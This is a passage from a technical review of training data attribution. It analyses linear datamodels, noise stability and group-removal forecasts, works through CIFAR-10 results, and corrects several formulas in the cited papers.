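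This probably happened when they estimated Shapley values on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their lasso was among the most accurate methods with few runs, but with more than 50 runs per example its error was slightly larger than that of KernelSHAP, a weighted regression without a lasso penalty. They attribute the difference to small non-zero weights.

In the extreme case, all 50,000 images have the same weight and there are no interactions or seed noise. Each weight, estimated by the difference between averages, is then √(M/N) standard errors from zero, where M is the number of runs and N is the number of images. With 300,000 runs this is only 2.4, so screening at 4.65 standard errors would find about 1 per cent of the images, although all the images together explain all of the variance. The lasso bound gives no advantage because k equals N, but least squares recovers every weight exactly.

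The total weight of a group of images can be estimated precisely even when the individual weights cannot. Suppose 400 similar images each have a weight of 0.005, estimated with a standard error of 0.0037. None would pass the screening cut-off except by luck, but their weights add up to 2.0, and the standard error of the sum is about 0.07. This holds if the group was chosen in advance, for example by clustering the images. If researchers choose the images with the largest estimates, the estimated total will be too high. For example, if all 50,000 true weights were zero, the 100 largest estimates would still add up to about 1.2.

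### What 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks gave

Ilyas and colleagues trained their 300,000 networks, each on half of the training set, at about 40,000 a day on a machine with eight GPUs. For the regressions, the inclusion variables alone took up about 60 gigabytes, and there were 60,000 datamodels to fit, one for each training and test image. Existing lasso software either ran out of memory or was too slow, so they wrote a solver that fitted the datamodels for all test images in one pass. For each test image, they tried 100 values of λ on 250,000 runs, chose the best using the other 50,000, and refitted on all 300,000. When the target was itself a training image, they excluded the runs that contained it. At p = 0.5, this halves the data and raises the standard errors by about 40 per cent.

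Ilyas and colleagues plotted the average squared error on new subsets against M, the number of networks trained. They compared it with the error of a perfect predictor of f, which comes from seed noise alone. A linear datamodel's error also includes the residual and the error in its estimated weights, and only the error in the weights can fall to zero as M grows. They found that the curve levels off only with many more networks than influence studies usually train.

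In a separate comparison, they changed the number of runs, the output and the estimator one at a time:

| Estimator | Runs | Output | Rank correlation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 25,000 | Correctness | 0.028 | – |
| Difference between averages | 100,000 | Correctness | 0.053 | – |
| Difference between averages | 100,000 | Margin | 0.213 | 2.05 |
| Lasso | 100,000 | Margin | 0.320 | 1.38 |

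These correlations are computed separately for each test image and then averaged. The correlation of 0.99 reported for the same method is computed over all the images together, after averaging over 100 networks per subset, which removes most of the seed noise.

The standard-error formula explains much of the table. Let b = B_1/σ², the share of the single-run variance due to single examples. Predictions built from differences between averages should have a correlation with single-run outputs of about

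b/√(b + N/M).

The first row gives b = 0.04. The formula then predicts 0.054 for the second row, compared with the observed 0.053. The third row gives b = 0.175, so single examples explain roughly four times as much of the variance for margins as for correctness. These estimates are rough because they treat rank correlations as ordinary correlations and all test images as alike.

The same calculation explains why Ilyas and colleagues found that a fit to 300,000 networks without a penalty predicted new outputs worse than a lasso fit to only 10,000. With b = 0.175, the expected squared error of least squares is (1 − b)·M/(M − N) times σ², or 0.99σ², which is almost the same as the error from always guessing the mean. A well-tuned lasso can do at least as well as guessing the mean, even with few runs, because a large enough λ sets every weight to zero. The remaining 82 per cent of the variance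 is a mixture of seed noise and interactions, and these figures don't show how much comes from each.

### Cheaper subset outcomes

All three estimators need outputs for many subsets, but these don't have to come from full training runs. In their larger experiments, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the main model on each subset instead of training a new one. On CIFAR-10 with 50 poisoned images, this made about 18,700 runs feasible and raised the share of poisoned images found from 54 to 87 per cent. However, fine-tuning starts from a model that was already trained on the omitted examples, so it defines a different output function than training from scratch does.

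Zhang and colleagues avoid training on each subset. They start from one pretrained model and compute its outputs and gradients once for every relevant example. They treat the output as a linear function of the change in the model's parameters. For a classifier, finding the best change for a given subset becomes a logistic regression with the gradients as features. A random projection shortens the gradient vectors, so each regression takes seconds. The fitted change gives an approximate output on the test data, which replaces the result of a training run.

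The measured error of the linear approximation, relative to the model's output, averaged 1.02 per cent on CIFAR-10, 2.40 per cent on modular arithmetic, 0.51 per cent on tasks where the units were examples in a prompt, and 0.43 per cent on robot manipulation. The arithmetic figure is above the "less than 2%" given in the paper's summary. For prompt examples, the linear approximation is taken around the text's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. On the prompt tasks, the error ranged from 0.07 to 1.8 per cent across four language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

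Small relative errors in the output do not guarantee accurate weights. A 1 per cent error on a margin of 5 is 0.05, about three times the screening cut-off of 0.017. An error that is the same for every subset only shifts the constant term, but if the error depends on which examples are present, it biases the weights, and using more subsets cannot remove that bias. A more informative test would compare the error with the variation in output between subsets. The theoretical guarantee does not ensure accurate weights either, because it bounds the approximate model's training loss rather than the error in its test output.

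The method is therefore easier to trust for a few large groups than for thousands of single images. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues divided the training set into 50 groups of 1,000 images, each large enough that it can change the output by much more than the approximation error. Outcomes that take little compute still help only if researchers use enough of them. In the arithmetic experiments, they fitted their surrogates to 40 subsets of 25 groups. Plain least squares would have only 14 more runs than unknowns, and the errors in its weights would nearly triple its squared prediction error.

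*MAGIC* (2025) differentiates through a single deterministic training run to find how the output responds to the weight of each example, so it doesn't require training models on subsets. The derivatives are taken at the full training set, so, like influence functions, they miss the effect of removing a group of redundant examples together.

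## Measuring how much a linear datamodel misses

A linear datamodel misses the interactions between training examples, no matter how many networks we train. These interactions make up the residual B_2 + B_3 + …. Saunshi and colleagues found a way to estimate the residual without estimating any weights, by comparing the outputs of models trained on partly overlapping subsets.

### Noise stability

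A random subset z is drawn at density p. For a second subset z′, each example's status is copied from z with probability ρ. Otherwise its status is drawn afresh, with probability p of inclusion. *On Approximability of Satisfiable k-CSPs* (2023), a paper in theoretical computer science, defines correlated inputs this way. Both subsets have density p, and ρ is the correlation between an example's inclusion in z and its inclusion in z′. The subsets are independent at ρ = 0 and identical at ρ = 1.

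An example is in z with probability p. It is then also in z′ if its status was copied, or if it was redrawn and included, which together have probability ρ + (1−ρ)p. The expected number of shared examples is therefore

p(p + ρ(1−p))N.

Saunshi and colleagues give the expected overlap as (p + ρ(1−p))N, which omits a factor of p. With 10,000 examples, p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the correct overlap is 2,750. Their expression gives 5,500, which is more than the 5,000 examples in an average subset. The error does not affect their later results, which depend only on the correlation.

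The *noise stability* of f is h(ρ) = E[f(z)·f(z′)]. To calculate it, replace both outputs with their Fourier expansions and average each product φ_S(z)·φ_T(z′). An example in only one of the sets S and T contributes a factor with mean zero, and an example in both contributes E[φ_i(z)·φ_i(z′)] = ρ. Only the products with S = T survive, and each of them averages ρ to the power of the number of examples in S. This gives

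h(ρ) = B_0 + B_1·ρ + B_2·ρ² + … + B_N·ρ^N.

When the output is 1 only if both examples are included, f = z1·z2, and the formula gives (1 + 2ρ + ρ²)/16 at p = 0.5. Direct calculation gives the same result, because the product of the outputs on the two subsets is 1 only when both examples are in both subsets, which has probability ((1+ρ)/4)².

The residual depends on only three features of this curve: its height at ρ = 0, which is the squared mean B_0; its height at ρ = 1, which is E[f²]; and its slope at ρ = 0, which is B_1, as O'Donnell points out. Subtracting B_0 and B_1 from E[f²] leaves the residual, B_2 + B_3 + ….

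### A bound from a single value of ρ

Saunshi and colleagues first use noise stability to explain why linear datamodels fit so well. Two correlated subsets consist of a common core and two different random additions. With enough training data, they argue, the additions should hardly change the model's behaviour on a test input, so the *normalised noise stability* h(ρ)/h(1) should be close to 1. Their Theorem 3.1 then bounds the *normalised residual*, which is the residual divided by E[f²]:

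(B_2 + B_3 + …)/E[f²] ≤ (1 − h(ρ)/h(1))/(1 − ρ²).

The proof takes two lines. Write R for the residual. For ρ between 0 and 1, ρ·B_1 is at most B_1, and ρ^k is at most ρ² for every k of two or more. Therefore

h(ρ) ≤ B_0 + B_1 + ρ²·R = h(1) − (1 − ρ²)·R,

and rearranging gives the theorem.

Replacing ρ·B_1 with B_1 makes the bound much looser when ρ is small. For an exactly linear function with mean zero, the normalised noise stability is ρ, so the bound on the normalised residual is (1−ρ)/(1−ρ²), or 1/(1+ρ). The true residual is zero, but the bound is 0.95 at ρ = 0.05, 0.67 at ρ = 0.5, and never below 0.5.

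No other function with mean zero gives a smaller bound. When k ≥ 1, ρ^k is at most ρ, so the normalised noise stability is at most ρ and the bound is at least 1/(1+ρ). Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contain the same observation for balanced functions with outputs of −1 and +1, among which only functions of degree one have a noise stability of ρ.

The theorem can therefore guarantee a small normalised residual only if the squared mean makes up much of E[f²]. Similarly, the argument about a common core gives a reason to expect that the output varies little compared with its average, but not that the remaining variation is additive. Suppose two outputs both have mean 5 and variance 1, one with all its variance in degree one and the other with all its variance in degree two. At ρ = 0.05, the theorem bounds their normalised residuals by 0.037 and 0.038, although a linear datamodel explains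 all of the first output's variance and none of the second's.

### Estimating the residual without the weights

Using several values of ρ gives much more information, because it shows the shape of the curve. The algorithm of Saunshi and colleagues takes an output function, a budget of n evaluations, a list of values of ρ, and the degree d of a polynomial. It has six steps:

1. Divide the budget equally between the listed values of ρ and a separate estimate at ρ = 1.
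2. For each listed ρ, draw correlated pairs of subsets, train on both members of each pair, multiply the two outputs, and average the products. This is an unbiased estimate of h(ρ).
3. Fit a polynomial of degree d to these estimates by least squares. Every coefficient must be zero or more, because each B_k is a sum of squares.
4. Keep the constant and the linear coefficient as estimates of B_0 and B_1, and discard the others.
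5. Estimate h(1), which is E[f²], from the rest of the budget.
6. Return this estimate minus the estimates of B_0 and B_1.

Step 4 discards the higher coefficients because they mix several degrees. In a quadratic fit, for example, the last coefficient includes B_2 and part of the higher-degree terms. Subtracting from h(1) accounts for all the higher degrees at once.

Theorem 3.2 covers the quadratic version with the values 0, ρ and 2ρ. With ρ = √ε, on the order of 1/ε³ evaluations are enough to estimate the residual to within ε with high probability. This count does not depend on N, the number of training examples. By comparison, Saunshi and colleagues state that learning the datamodel by linear regression takes on the order of N/ε² evaluations in the worst case. The proof of Theorem 3.2 assumes that the output is bounded, which the margin is not, and the constants are unspecified.

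The reason for a quadratic is that B_1 is a slope at ρ = 0, which the algorithm has to infer from points some distance away. A straight line through h(0) and h(ρ) has slope B_1 + B_2·ρ + B_3·ρ² + …, so its error is proportional to ρ. Making ρ smaller reduces this error, but it magnifies the sampling errors in h, which are divided by ρ. The quadratic through three points has the slope

(4·h(ρ) − h(2ρ) − 3·h(0))/(2ρ)

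at zero. Here B_2 cancels exactly, and the largest remaining error is 2·B_3·ρ². For z1·z2 at p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, a line gives a slope of 0.131 and the quadratic gives the true value, 0.125.

If each h has a sampling error of about 1/√n, the best choice of ρ leaves a total error on the order of n^(−1/4) for a line and n^(−1/3) for a quadratic. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ evaluations for a line and 1/ε³ for a quadratic. For degree d, the number is 1/ε^(2+2/d), with constants that grow with d. Saunshi and colleagues expect higher degrees to help, but leave the question open.

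The constants matter at realistic budgets. Fitting the polynomial at ρ = 0, 0.1 and 0.2 amplifies equal-sized sampling errors in the estimates of h about 25-fold in the estimated residual. Adding ρ = 1 reduces the amplification to about eightfold but overcounts interactions of degree three and above by about 20%. The smaller amplification probably explains why Saunshi and colleagues got more stable fits when they included ρ = 1, although their theorem does not use it.

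### Results on CIFAR-10

Saunshi and colleagues tested the algorithm on 10,000 of CIFAR-10's training images. At p = 0.5, each network trained on about 5,000 of them and reached an average accuracy of about 71 per cent. For each ρ of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, they drew 600 pairs of subsets and trained ten networks with different seeds on each subset. This took 12,000 networks per value of ρ, or 36,000 in total, and each took about 30 seconds to train. The outputs were the margins on 1,000 test images.

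In their main analysis, they fitted a quadratic to the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. Almost half of the test images had an estimated normalised residual below 0.1, which they say echoes the good linear fits that Ilyas and colleagues found. The linear fit was best for images that the networks got confidently right or confidently wrong on average, and much worse for images near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero. They had no explanation for this pattern and suggested studying it in future work.

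The estimates for single images are imprecise. Fitting a cubic instead of a quadratic made little difference, but when 0.1 and 0.2 were replaced with 0.05 and 0.1, the two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of only about 0.8. For an output with mean zero and variance 1, an average over 600 pairs has a standard error of about 0.04. The eightfold growth in error raises this to about a third of the variance. That figure doesn't account for the requirement that coefficients be nonnegative, which rules out some impossible values.

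At this scale, the algorithm did not save any training either. If Saunshi and colleagues had trained one network on each of 36,000 different subsets, they would have had more runs than training images and could have fitted the datamodel by least squares. The algorithm's independence from N is an advantage only for much larger training sets.

### Dividing by the variance

A bigger problem is that the normalised residual divides by E[f²], which includes the squared mean, so a large mean can make a poor fit look excellent. Suppose an output has mean 5 and variance 1, and all of the variance comes from degree-two terms. The best linear datamodel predicts 5 for every subset and explains none of the variance, but the normalised residual is only 1/26, or about 0.038.

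Part of the link between fit and margin therefore follows from the definition. Suppose that, for every test image, the margin has variance 1 and a linear datamodel explains 70 per cent of that variance. The normalised residual is then 0.30 for an image with an average margin of 0, 0.15 for an average of 1, and 0.03 for an average of 3. This is the pattern that Saunshi and colleagues found, even though the linear fit here is equally good for every image.

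Large average margins could produce the other results too. About 44 per cent of the test images had a normalised noise stability above 0.9. Because h(ρ) is at most B_0 plus ρ times the variance, a value this high at ρ ≤ 0.2 requires the squared mean to be at least seven times the variance. The normalised residual is then at most 1/8, even if all the variance comes from interactions. Saunshi and colleagues also found that noise stability at ρ = 0.05 correlates strongly with the estimated quality of fit, and took this as support for Theorem 3.1. But both quantities have E[f²] in the denominator, so they would correlate regardless of the interactions.

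None of this shows that the linear fits were poor. The algorithm already estimates B_0, so dividing the same residuals by the variance, h(1) − B_0, would give the unexplained share without new training. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), which studies interactions between features inside a neural network, defines its residual this way. In that paper, a residual of 0.05 means that individual effects explain 95 per cent of the variance.

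### Bounds from one correlation

Theorem 3.1 has a more useful counterpart once the mean has been removed. Let c be the ordinary correlation between f(z) and f(z′), and let w be the degree-one share. Dividing each B_k by the variance turns the noise-stability formula into

c = w·ρ + (degree-two share)·ρ² + (degree-three share)·ρ³ + ….

All the shares are zero or more, so c is at least w·ρ. The shares above degree one add up to 1 − w, and each is multiplied by at most ρ², so c is at most w·ρ + (1−w)·ρ². Solving both inequalities for w gives

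(c − ρ²)/(ρ − ρ²) ≤ w ≤ c/ρ.

If the outputs have a correlation c of 0.45 at ρ = 0.5, a linear datamodel explains between 80 and 90 per cent of the variance. For an exactly linear function, c = ρ and both bounds equal 1. *An Improved Linear Programming Bound on the Average Distance* (2019) uses similar reasoning in the other direction. It separates out the mean, then uses the degree-one weight of a two-valued function to bound its noise stability.

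The table applies both approaches to functions with outputs of 0 and 1, at p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5.

| Output is 1 when the subset has | Normalised residual | Bound from Theorem 3.1 | Degree-one share | Bounds on the share from c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two examples | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| Either of two examples | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| At least 2 of 3 examples | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.81 |
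| At least half of a very large group | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Exactly one of two examples | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 to 0.50 |

A linear datamodel fits the two functions in the top rows equally well. It has the same squared error on both and explains the same share of the variance. Their normalised residuals differ by a factor of three only because one function's output is usually 0 and the other's is usually 1.

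The lower bound is exact when every interaction involves two training examples, and loose when many interactions are of high degree, as for the large group. A smaller ρ brings the bounds closer together, to 0.55 and 0.64 for the large group at ρ = 0.2, but it also magnifies sampling error. With 600 pairs at ρ = 0.5, c has a standard error of about 0.03, so the standard error is about 0.07 for the upper bound and 0.13 for the lower. At ρ = 0.05, the upper bound's standard error is 0.8, too large for the bound to be useful. With 5,000 pairs at ρ = 0.5, the standard errors fall to 0.02 for the upper bound and 0.05 for the lower.

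With pairs at several values of ρ, one can plot c/ρ against ρ. The curve approaches w as ρ approaches 0 and never decreases as ρ grows. Any rise is due entirely to interactions. When two examples are both needed, the curve is a straight line from 0.67 near ρ = 0 to 1 at ρ = 1.

### Seed noise at ρ = 1

Seed noise does not bias the estimates of h(ρ) when the two subsets in a pair are different and their training runs use independent seeds. The noise in one output is then unrelated to the noise in the other, so it averages out of the product, and one run per subset is enough.

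At ρ = 1 the subsets are identical, but training once and squaring the output overestimates f² on average. The square of an average over T runs has expected value f² + V/T, where V is the variance of the seed noise. The algorithm subtracts B_0 and B_1 from this total, so the extra V/T ends up in the residual and can be mistaken for an interaction.

Seed noise can be larger than the variation in f across subsets. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* measured seed noise with 40 training runs on each of 300 random halves of CIFAR-10. For the median test image, the variance from seed noise was 3.43 times the variance of f over subsets. The ratio was 0.19 for a BERT model fine-tuned on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text.

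With a ratio of 3.43 and ten runs per subset, seed noise would add 0.343 to a variance of 1. An exactly linear function with mean zero would then appear to have an unexplained share of 26 per cent. If the polynomial fit also includes ρ = 1, the noise bends the fitted curve, and the apparent share rises to 32 per cent. The noise also lowers the bounds from c, because the added variance reduces the correlation. A true correlation of 0.45 at ρ = 0.5 would appear as 0.34, and the bounds on the degree-one share would fall from 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.34 and 0.67.

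Saunshi and colleagues drew pairs only for ρ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, so they probably estimated h(1) by squaring their ten-run averages. If so, their residuals are too high. After division by E[f²], the excess is largest where the average margin is near zero, which would further exaggerate the poor fit near the decision boundary. The noise ratio could be different for networks trained on 5,000 images.

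One correction is to split the runs on each subset into two independent groups and multiply the two groups' average outputs, which makes h(1) unbiased like the other estimates. Another is to calculate the variance between runs on the same subset, average it over subsets, divide by the number of runs per subset, and subtract the result. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* uses this second correction for a similar purpose. Both corrections need only two runs per subset.

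### Comparison with predictions on new subsets

The usual test of a datamodel is to fit it on some subsets and predict the outputs for others. For one test input, the held-out R² is 1 minus the mean squared prediction error divided by the variance of the output. Apart from seed noise, R² falls short of the degree-one share only because of errors in the weights. If the bounds from c put the share between 0.8 and 0.9 but the held-out R² is 0.6, more runs could raise R² by at least 0.2, and interactions account for at most 0.2 of the variance. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned a model on factual associations, a linear datamodel had a held-out R² of 0.579, compared with 0.668 for a non-linear one. These R² values alone do not show how much the linear datamodel would have improved with more runs.

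The degree-one share for CIFAR-10 can be estimated from published results using the noise ratio. The comparison of estimators by Ilyas and colleagues implied that single examples account for about 17.5 per cent of the variance of single-run margins. The noise ratio of 3.43 comes from networks with nearly the same architecture and training settings, although their recorded output was the log-odds rather than the margin. At that ratio, f accounts for 1/4.43, or about 22.6 per cent, of the single-run variance, so the degree-one share is 0.175 × 4.43, or about 78 per cent. This figure is rough because the calculation treats all test images as alike. The share would be 70 per cent with a ratio of 3 and 88 per cent with a ratio of 4.

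The lasso fitted to 100,000 of those networks did less well. Its rank correlation with single-run outputs was 0.320. Seed noise limits even a perfect predictor of f to a correlation of 1/√4.43, or 0.475, so the lasso's correlation with f itself was probably about 0.67, which corresponds to 45 per cent of f's variance. The gap between 45 and 78 per cent would come from errors in the lasso's weights.

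Ordinary random subsets can also give B_1 directly, without correlated pairs or accurate weights. Averaging (output − mean)·φ_i over M single runs estimates each degree-one Fourier coefficient with a squared error of about σ²/M, where σ² is the single-run variance. The sum of the N squared estimates therefore exceeds B_1 by about N·σ²/M, and subtracting that amount gives an estimate of B_1. For the 300,000 networks of Ilyas and colleagues, the correction is 0.167σ², and the standard error is only about 0.002σ². The method works because the squared errors of 50,000 poorly estimated weights have a predictable total. Part of the standard error grows with √N, so the advantage over noise stability shrinks as training sets get larger. Expressing B_1 as a share of the variance of f also requires estimating that variance, which takes at least two runs on some of the subsets.

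### Correlations pooled over test inputs

The correlation above 0.99 that Ilyas and colleagues report can be consistent with a degree-one share of 78 per cent because it is pooled over all test images. Easy images have high margins on almost every subset and hard ones have low margins. Predicting these differences between images raises the pooled correlation, although they have nothing to do with the choice of training examples.

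Suppose the average margin varies between test images with a standard deviation of 5, and that for each image f has a variance of 0.5 over subsets. A predictor that always gives an image's average margin has a pooled correlation of √(25/25.5), or 0.990. A datamodel that also explains 78 per cent of the variance for each image has a pooled correlation of 0.998. For a single image, the first predictor explains none of the variance over subsets, while the datamodel has a correlation of 0.88. A predictor that uses only the averages reaches a pooled correlation of 0.99 whenever the standard deviation between images is at least about seven times the typical standard deviation over subsets.

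Ilyas and colleagues also show that predictions and outputs still lie close to a line within single images, but they plot only three, chosen at random. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* and *TRAK*, in its linear datamodeling score, avoid pooling by calculating a correlation for each test input and then averaging. But the linear datamodeling score is a rank correlation, so unlike R², it would not change if every weight were twice as large as it should be. A pooled correlation is easier to interpret next to the score of a predictor that gives each test input its average output. Calculating that baseline score takes no extra training.

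## Predicting the effect of removing a group of examples

A linear datamodel predicts the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their weights. The degree-one share describes the error over random subsets, so it does not determine how accurate the prediction is for a particular removal.

### The average effect of a deletion

The group influence of a group I of training examples is the expected fall in the model's output when we draw a random training subset at density p and then delete whichever members of I are in it.

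Deleting example i sets φ_i to −√(p/(1−p)), whatever its value was before. The variables outside the group still average zero, so every Fourier term that involves an outside example averages to zero too. This leaves only the sets S inside the group:

E[f after the deletion] = Σ_{S⊆I} f̂(S)·(−√(p/(1−p)))^|S|.

The empty set contributes the mean of f, and each single example contributes −p·θ_i, because f̂({i}) = s·θ_i and s·√(p/(1−p)) = p. Subtracting the whole sum from the mean gives Theorem 4.1 of Saunshi and colleagues:

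group influence = p·Σ_{i∈I} θ_i − Σ_{S⊆I, |S|≥2} (−1)^|S|·(p/(1−p))^(|S|/2)·f̂(S).

The first term is the linear datamodel's prediction. It has a factor of p because each example has only probability p of being in the subset before the removal. The second term is a correction that depends only on interactions within the group.

When two examples are both needed, the forecast is 2p², the correction is −p², and the true influence is p². When either example suffices, the forecast is 2p(1−p) and the correction is +p². At p = 0.9, the forecast for the first pair is 1.62 and the true influence is 0.81, while for the second pair they are 0.18 and 0.99.

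### How large the correction can be

Lemma A.2 of Saunshi and colleagues bounds the correction, in absolute value, by

(1−p)^(−|I|/2)·√residual.

They prove it by applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the Fourier coefficients, but there is a more direct argument. A random subset contains no examples from the group with probability (1−p)^|I|. If the datamodel's predictions for those subsets are wrong by e on average, those errors add at least e²·(1−p)^|I| to the residual, so e cannot exceed the bound. The size of the correction is e, because the datamodel and f have the same mean before the deletion.

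For a group of 20 examples, the factor multiplying √residual is 2.9 at p = 0.1, 1,024 at p = 0.5 and 10 billion at p = 0.9. If the output lies between 0 and 1, the bound at p = 0.5 is useful only when the residual is below about one millionth.

A datamodel can have a tiny average error and still miss almost the entire effect of deleting a group of examples. For example, if 20 images are interchangeable and the model's output is 1 when at least one of them is included and 0 otherwise, the best linear datamodel at p = 0.5 is nearly constant. It is badly wrong only when all 20 images are missing, which happens in about one subset in a million, so its residual is only 0.00000095, with a square root of 0.00098. But it predicts an influence of 0.00002 for deleting all 20, while the true influence is 1.00, so the error almost exactly reaches the bound of 1.00.

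### Five supporting examples

Suppose the output is 1 when the training subset contains at least three of five supporting examples, and 0 otherwise. If we delete three of the five, at most two can remain and the output is always 0. The true influence of the deleted group is therefore the probability that the subset contained at least three of the five before the deletion.

At p = 0.5, that probability is 0.50. Each example has a weight of 6p²(1−p)² = 0.375, so the forecast is 0.5 × 3 × 0.375 = 0.56. The pair coefficients are zero at this density, so the correction of −0.06 comes from the single triple inside the group.

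At p = 0.9, each weight is only 0.0486, because a subset rarely contains exactly two of the other four examples. The forecast is 0.13, but the true influence is 0.99. Including the three pairs inside the group would add 0.52 to the forecast, and including the triple would add the remaining 0.34.

When the deletion starts from the full training set, every example is certainly present, so the forecast is simply the sum of the weights:

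| Examples removed from the full set | True fall in output | Forecast, weights at p = 0.5 | Forecast, weights at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.88 | 0.24 |

The weights from p = 0.5 predict the effect of removing three examples well but the effect of removing two badly. The weights from p = 0.9 are nearly right for removing one example but far too small for removing three or more, even though they come from subsets much closer to the full training set.

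### An exponential gap

Lemma 4.2 of Saunshi and colleagues extends this example to larger groups. The output is 1 when more than half of the supporting examples are present, and p is above 0.5. For a group of g supporting examples, the lemma states that

group influence ≥ (2(1−p))^(1−g)/g × (the sum of the g average influences).

At p = 0.75, the multiplier is 2^(g−1)/g, which nearly doubles with each extra example once the group is large. With 20 supporting examples and a group of four, the four weights sum to 0.079 and the multiplier is 2, so the lemma gives a minimum influence of 0.16. The true influence is 0.18, about three times the linear forecast of 0.06.

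The proof approximates binomial coefficients with Stirling's formula, then treats the logarithm of a binomial probability as a linear function of the fraction removed, starting from zero. The result is therefore approximate and suits groups that make up a small part of a large supporting set. For three of five examples at p = 0.9, the stated minimum is 1.2, above the true value of 0.99. For 10 of 20 at p = 0.75, the stated minimum is about 10, although the output cannot fall by more than 1. The gap can grow exponentially only because the individual weights are so small at high densities.

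### What happened when researchers removed images

Ilyas and colleagues retrained models to test how well datamodels predict the effect of removing training examples. For 300 CIFAR-10 test images, they deleted groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set, up to 2.6 per cent of the data. They retrained 10 or 20 times without each group and compared the average fall in the margin with the sum of the group's datamodel weights. They ran similar tests for 100 satellite images. They chose some groups by the largest or most negative datamodel weights, and others by methods that don't depend on the datamodel: influence functions, a related gradient score called TracIn, and similarity in a pretrained network's internal representation.

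Across all these removals, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images. Saunshi and colleagues note that the effects in these experiments grew in proportion to the number of images removed, or more slowly.

The researchers then looked for removals that the forecasts would get wrong. When they deleted up to 10,240 images, a fifth of CIFAR-10, the results scattered more widely but the correlation remained high. It was somewhat lower but still high for groups chosen by influence functions and TracIn, including images those methods rated as harmful. The forecasts also worked when the researchers deleted a group and then trained on a random half of the remaining images, which is close to the average in Theorem 4.1. The forecasts predicted the effects of removals on a larger network, ResNet-18, though less accurately than for the network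 used to fit them.

However, a correlation pooled over group sizes is a weak test of additivity. Suppose the forecast grows in proportion to the number of images removed, while the true effect grows only with the square root of that number. Over eight groups that double in size from 10 to 1,280, the two still have a correlation of 0.97, even though a forecast that is correct for 10 images is 11 times too large for 1,280. Ilyas and colleagues also give better evidence, plots of forecasts against actual effects in which the points lie roughly along a line, even for single test images.

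Ranking images by their weights requires less accurate weights than forecasting a total effect. Ilyas and colleagues searched for the fewest training images whose removal would make the average margin on a test image negative. They removed the highest-weighted images in groups of increasing size, retrained each time, and interpolated to estimate how many removals would bring the margin to zero. For a fifth of the test images, fewer than 40 removals were enough by this estimate, whereas the best alternative ranking needed more than 600. But when they retrained after removing the estimated number of images, only 67 per cent of the test images had a negative average margin. Removing 20 per cent more images raised this to 92 per cent.

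### Why the worst case did not appear

Part of the explanation is that the recorded output is a margin, and margins don't saturate as probabilities do. The bound also allows for the unlikely case in which the signs of the terms align. A group of 20 has 1,048,555 subsets with two or more members, and at p = 0.5 the correction adds or subtracts each one's Fourier coefficient. To reach the factor of 1,024, all these terms must have the same sign and similar sizes. If their signs were independent, the correction would typically be the square root of the sum of their squares, which is at most √residual.

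Most interactions probably also lie outside any given group. Suppose the residual came entirely from pairs and was spread equally over all 1.25 billion pairs of CIFAR-10 training images. A group of 20 contains 190 of those pairs. Even if all 190 coefficients had the same sign, the correction would be only 0.005·√residual.

Both arguments are weaker for a group of similar images. Interactions may well be concentrated in such groups, and *ProxySPEX* found mainly redundant interactions among highly similar images, so many of the pairwise interactions would have the same sign. People often choose to remove such groups, for example all the photographs from one source or all copies of one document.

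### From random subsets to the full training set

Theorem 4.1 averages over the rest of the training data, but most removal questions concern the full dataset, where interactions between removed and retained examples don't average out. At p = 0.5, every φ_i is 1 in the full dataset, and removing example i changes it to −1. A Fourier term therefore changes sign if its set contains an odd number of removed examples, and otherwise stays the same. The exact effect of the removal is

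2·Σ f̂(S), over all sets S with an odd number of removed examples.

The Fourier terms for single examples add up to the datamodel's forecast. The term for a pair inside the removed group cancels out, so weights fitted at p = 0.5 correctly forecast a fall of 1 when both examples are removed, whether the output required both or either one was enough. Terms do not cancel for pairs with one removed and one retained example, and removing 20 images from CIFAR-10 leaves 999,600 of these pairs, as well as all the larger sets that contain an odd number of removed images.

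A small average error at density p does not bound this sum, because the full dataset is a single corner of the cube, with probability p^N. At p = 0.5 and N = 50,000, the argument behind Lemma A.2 would bound the error there only by 2^25,000·√residual.

The training runs contain little direct evidence about chosen removals either. Among 300,000 networks trained on random halves of the data, about 290 would be trained without any of ten given images. For 20 given images, there is a 75 per cent chance that every network's training set includes at least one of them. Any network trained without all 20 would also be trained without about half of the other images. The results of Ilyas and colleagues on chosen removals are therefore a separate finding about those datasets and networks, not guaranteed by the good fit on random subsets.

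### Forecasts from the full training set

Before datamodels existed, researchers predicted the effect of removing a group by summing the influence functions of its examples. Influence functions are derivatives at the full dataset, so they avoid the change of density, but they assume that a large removal behaves like many tiny ones. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested these sums on logistic regression, which is quick to retrain. For each of five datasets, they formed 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training data. Many groups consisted of similar examples. The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions usually underestimated the size of the effect.

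For identical copies of one example, Koh and colleagues derive a formula for the underestimate. When r copies go, the effect is approximately

forecast/(1 − r·h),

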